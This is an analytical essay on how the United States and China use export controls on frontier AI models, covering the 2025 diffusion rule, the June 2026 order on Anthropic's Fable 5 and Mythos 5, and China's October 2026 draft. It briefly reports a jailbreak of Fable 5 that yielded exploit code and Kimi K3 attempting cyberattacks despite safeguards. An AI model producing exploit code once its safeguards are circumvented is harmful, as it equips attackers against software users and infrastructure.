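An American company that had trained a model large enough for the rule to cover would have needed a licence to send the weights to an Indian company. It could have answered prompts from India without a licence as long as the weights stayed on its American servers. It could also have posted the weights online without a licence, making them available to anyone, including the Chinese army.

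Andrew Reddie, who studies technology policy at Berkeley, says the exemption exists because nobody can practically contain weights after publication (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). This is a good reason not to control copies that are already public, but it does not justify exempting weights that a company is about to publish, which are still on its servers and as easy to control as a closed model's. The government could have treated the first posting as an export, although developers would probably have challenged this in court.

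Companies never had to comply with the control. The deadline was May 15, 2025, and two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled American innovation and treated dozens of countries as second-tier partners. The bureau promised a replacement, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) says it gave no date and did not describe the new rule's contents.

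### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a stricter control on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were released on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

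On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

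#### Why everyone lost access

The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that people sign up for an AI service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. Even an accurate location would not have shown that an engineer working in San Francisco was a foreign national. An American could also have passed the model's answers on to someone abroad.

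Many business customers had also built the models into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig warned that these customers might be making a deemed export whenever their software sent a foreign employee's request to Fable 5. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic, a closed developer, could comply with the order only by going much further than it required. Critics who call safeguard rules unworkable usually treat this kind of problem as specific to open weights. But Anthropic could at least comply by withdrawing the models, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

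#### Was the danger real?

David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Rozenshtein (2026) describes both positions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts unclear.

Anthropic later tested eight other models on the same task and reports that all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it. If it is right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. Assessing marginal risk, the central test in the government's 2024 inquiry into open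 weights, would have been useful before officials disabled a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about this on June 18. They asked, among other things, whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated them all against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

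#### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review, Lutnick's letter oddly relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, while restricting people from everywhere. More seriously, a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which normally means revealing it to someone. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

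The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. In response, the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original source code this way, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. But he finds it far from clear that remote use is an export. The House evidently had doubts too, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to foreign remote access.

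Rozenshtein considers model weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law because they are the technology itself. The law therefore fits sharing weights better than it fits the online service that the government restricted. Publishing a model's weights clearly gives foreigners the technology, but it falls outside the controls mainly because published material is excluded.

#### How the order ended

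A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Anthropic and the government settled their dispute by negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

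Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing.

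The filter and the list of approved users both depended on Anthropic running the models itself, so neither would have worked for a model whose weights were already public. An open-weight developer could still promise to give officials access before releasing the model to the public.

### China's draft of October 2026

Chinese officials had been considering limits on their own companies for months. In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the strictest option was a ban on public release. On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to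 keep AI secure. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so the talks had not ended open-weight releases.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It would add 40 technologies, 14 to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI, including the core technologies of large language models, AI agents, computing clusters and chip design.

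Two entries directly concern misuse. One covers using AI to generate malicious code and keep altering it, which can help the code escape detection. The other covers using AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

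Officials could read these entries narrowly, as covering specialised hacking tools, or broadly, as covering any model that is good at finding flaws, which now includes most leading models. The broad reading would do more against misuse, but it would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance that the vast majority of AI technologies will remain freely exportable.

#### Using a model and receiving it

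The draft exempts foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, website or app, as well as small versions that run on a user's device. The controls apply when restricted technology itself moves abroad, for example when a Chinese company installs a model on a foreign customer's servers. A Chinese company that runs a model abroad in its own cloud could get easier treatment.

China's proposal is nearly the reverse of what the United States did in June, when it restricted people who could use a model but never possess it. China would restrict possession and still allow use. This is the more sensible approach to preventing misuse, because a company that runs the model itself keeps its service's safeguards in place. However, the protection depends on how well those safeguards work. British and American evaluators found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks,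 and the draft would let foreigners keep using such a model online.

#### Registration of open releases

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open releases would go through a simpler procedure. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), which gives the official view, says they could qualify for automatic licensing. A company would still need the ministry's approval, but this should be close to a formality.

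From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies on the ministry's website beforehand. The requirement also covers exports already under way. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft.

On October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another AI company, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. This showed that open-weight developers could register, and these two had done so within six days of the draft's publication. It did not open a new market, because foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, as ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes.

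It is not yet clear how much power registration gives the government. China has for some years required AI companies to register services they offer to its public, and ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two scholars' conflicting views of what that system has become. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies merely have to file their security assessments. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Officials could also use the new export register like a licensing system without amending the catalogue.

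### Preventing misuse and staying ahead

Governments use export controls both to keep dangerous technology from people who would misuse it and to keep valuable technology from rivals. These aims can call for different rules. Preventing misuse requires controls only on dangerous technology, regardless of the user's nationality, whereas a government trying to stay ahead of rivals is concerned with nationality and may restrict a harmless technology only because it is profitable.

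The 2025 American rule was mainly meant to preserve the country's lead in AI and prevent the theft of model weights. It favored companies from allied countries, required secure storage, and took account of whether an equally good model was already freely available. It would not have stopped Americans from misusing a covered model, for example to attack a hospital.

The June order only partly matched the government's stated worry that attackers would use the jailbreak. It restricted foreigners, so an allied government's security team would have needed a licence while an American criminal would not. In the settlement, officials lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its filter, although the company still could not check its users' nationality. This suggests that misuse was a real concern and that export law was the quickest tool available.

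China's list more openly combines preventing misuse with protecting industry. The entry on malicious code and a proposed ban on exporting methods for genetically modifying dangerous microbes are meant to prevent misuse. The draft would also restrict exports of the technology for making solar cells and forbid companies to transfer ownership of certain gene therapy platforms to foreigners, which would protect industries in which China leads or hopes to lead. The entry on core language model technologies could serve either aim.

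Using export controls to gain a competitive advantage as well as to prevent misuse can weaken protection against misuse. Cheap open models have won Chinese companies many users abroad, so the Chinese government has a commercial reason to approve open releases quickly, even for models that could help attackers. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of its rivals might also spend its effort on blocking safe but valuable transfers. Critics doubt that this strategy works, and an essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

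Export controls also have a gap that better drafting could not close, because they deal with foreigners and borders. According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models would do little about misuse at home, and they would require developers to check who was downloading their models, which would destroy the core of open access. The objection about checking downloaders applies to a licence that depends on the recipient, but it applies less to a single decision about whether to publish a particular model, because nobody would have to check who was downloading it after the release was approved. Refusing permission to publish would also keep the weights from criminals at home, even though the law was meant to keep them from foreigners.

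### Who can stop a release, and when

The rules of the two countries differ most in how they treat the moment when a company first publishes a model.

| Action | US rule of January 2025 (rescinded) | US order of June 2026 (lifted) | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a model online | Not controlled | Licence required for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Exempt |
| A developer sends weights to one foreign company | Licence required for the largest closed models, with exceptions for allies | Licence required for the same two models | Controlled if the model contains listed technology |
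| A developer publishes new weights | Not controlled | Did not arise, because both models were closed | Registration now, and automatic licensing for eligible releases later |
| Someone copies weights that are already public | Not controlled | Not affected | Outside the controls |

All three necessarily leave existing public copies alone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the developer's decision to publish, and only China's draft applies controls there.

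Under both the 2025 American rule and the Chinese draft, sending weights privately to one foreign company can be harder than giving them to everyone. This makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, because a government can investigate a single customer and require it to guard the weights, but cannot do either for the whole world.

China's registration system is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can control an open release. DeepSeek and MiniMax have offices, staff and bank accounts in China, so the government can make them ask permission before they publish. American officials had no such power over Kimi K3, so they considered restricting its American users and hosts instead.

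Washington has similar practical power over American developers. After the June order, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". BIS could presumably send an "is informed" letter to a company preparing to publish a dangerous model. The existing rules control unpublished weights more easily than online access, so the government would have a stronger claim to be regulating an export than it had in June. But its constitutional position would be weaker, because it would be stopping a publication. A private letter with no published criteria or deadline would also closely resemble the system the judges rejected in *Bernstein*. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by writing a proper procedure into law.

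Chinese developers have much less protection from the courts, so Beijing can require permission with little risk of losing a lawsuit. This makes control easier but doesn't improve the decisions. As far as the ministry has explained the draft, easier treatment depends on how a company transfers a model, not on a test of what the model could do with its safeguards removed. A dangerous model could therefore be registered as easily as a harmless one. CNAS warns that officials without reliable measurements of dangerous capabilities will misjudge some models, and that an open model approved by mistake spreads around the world.
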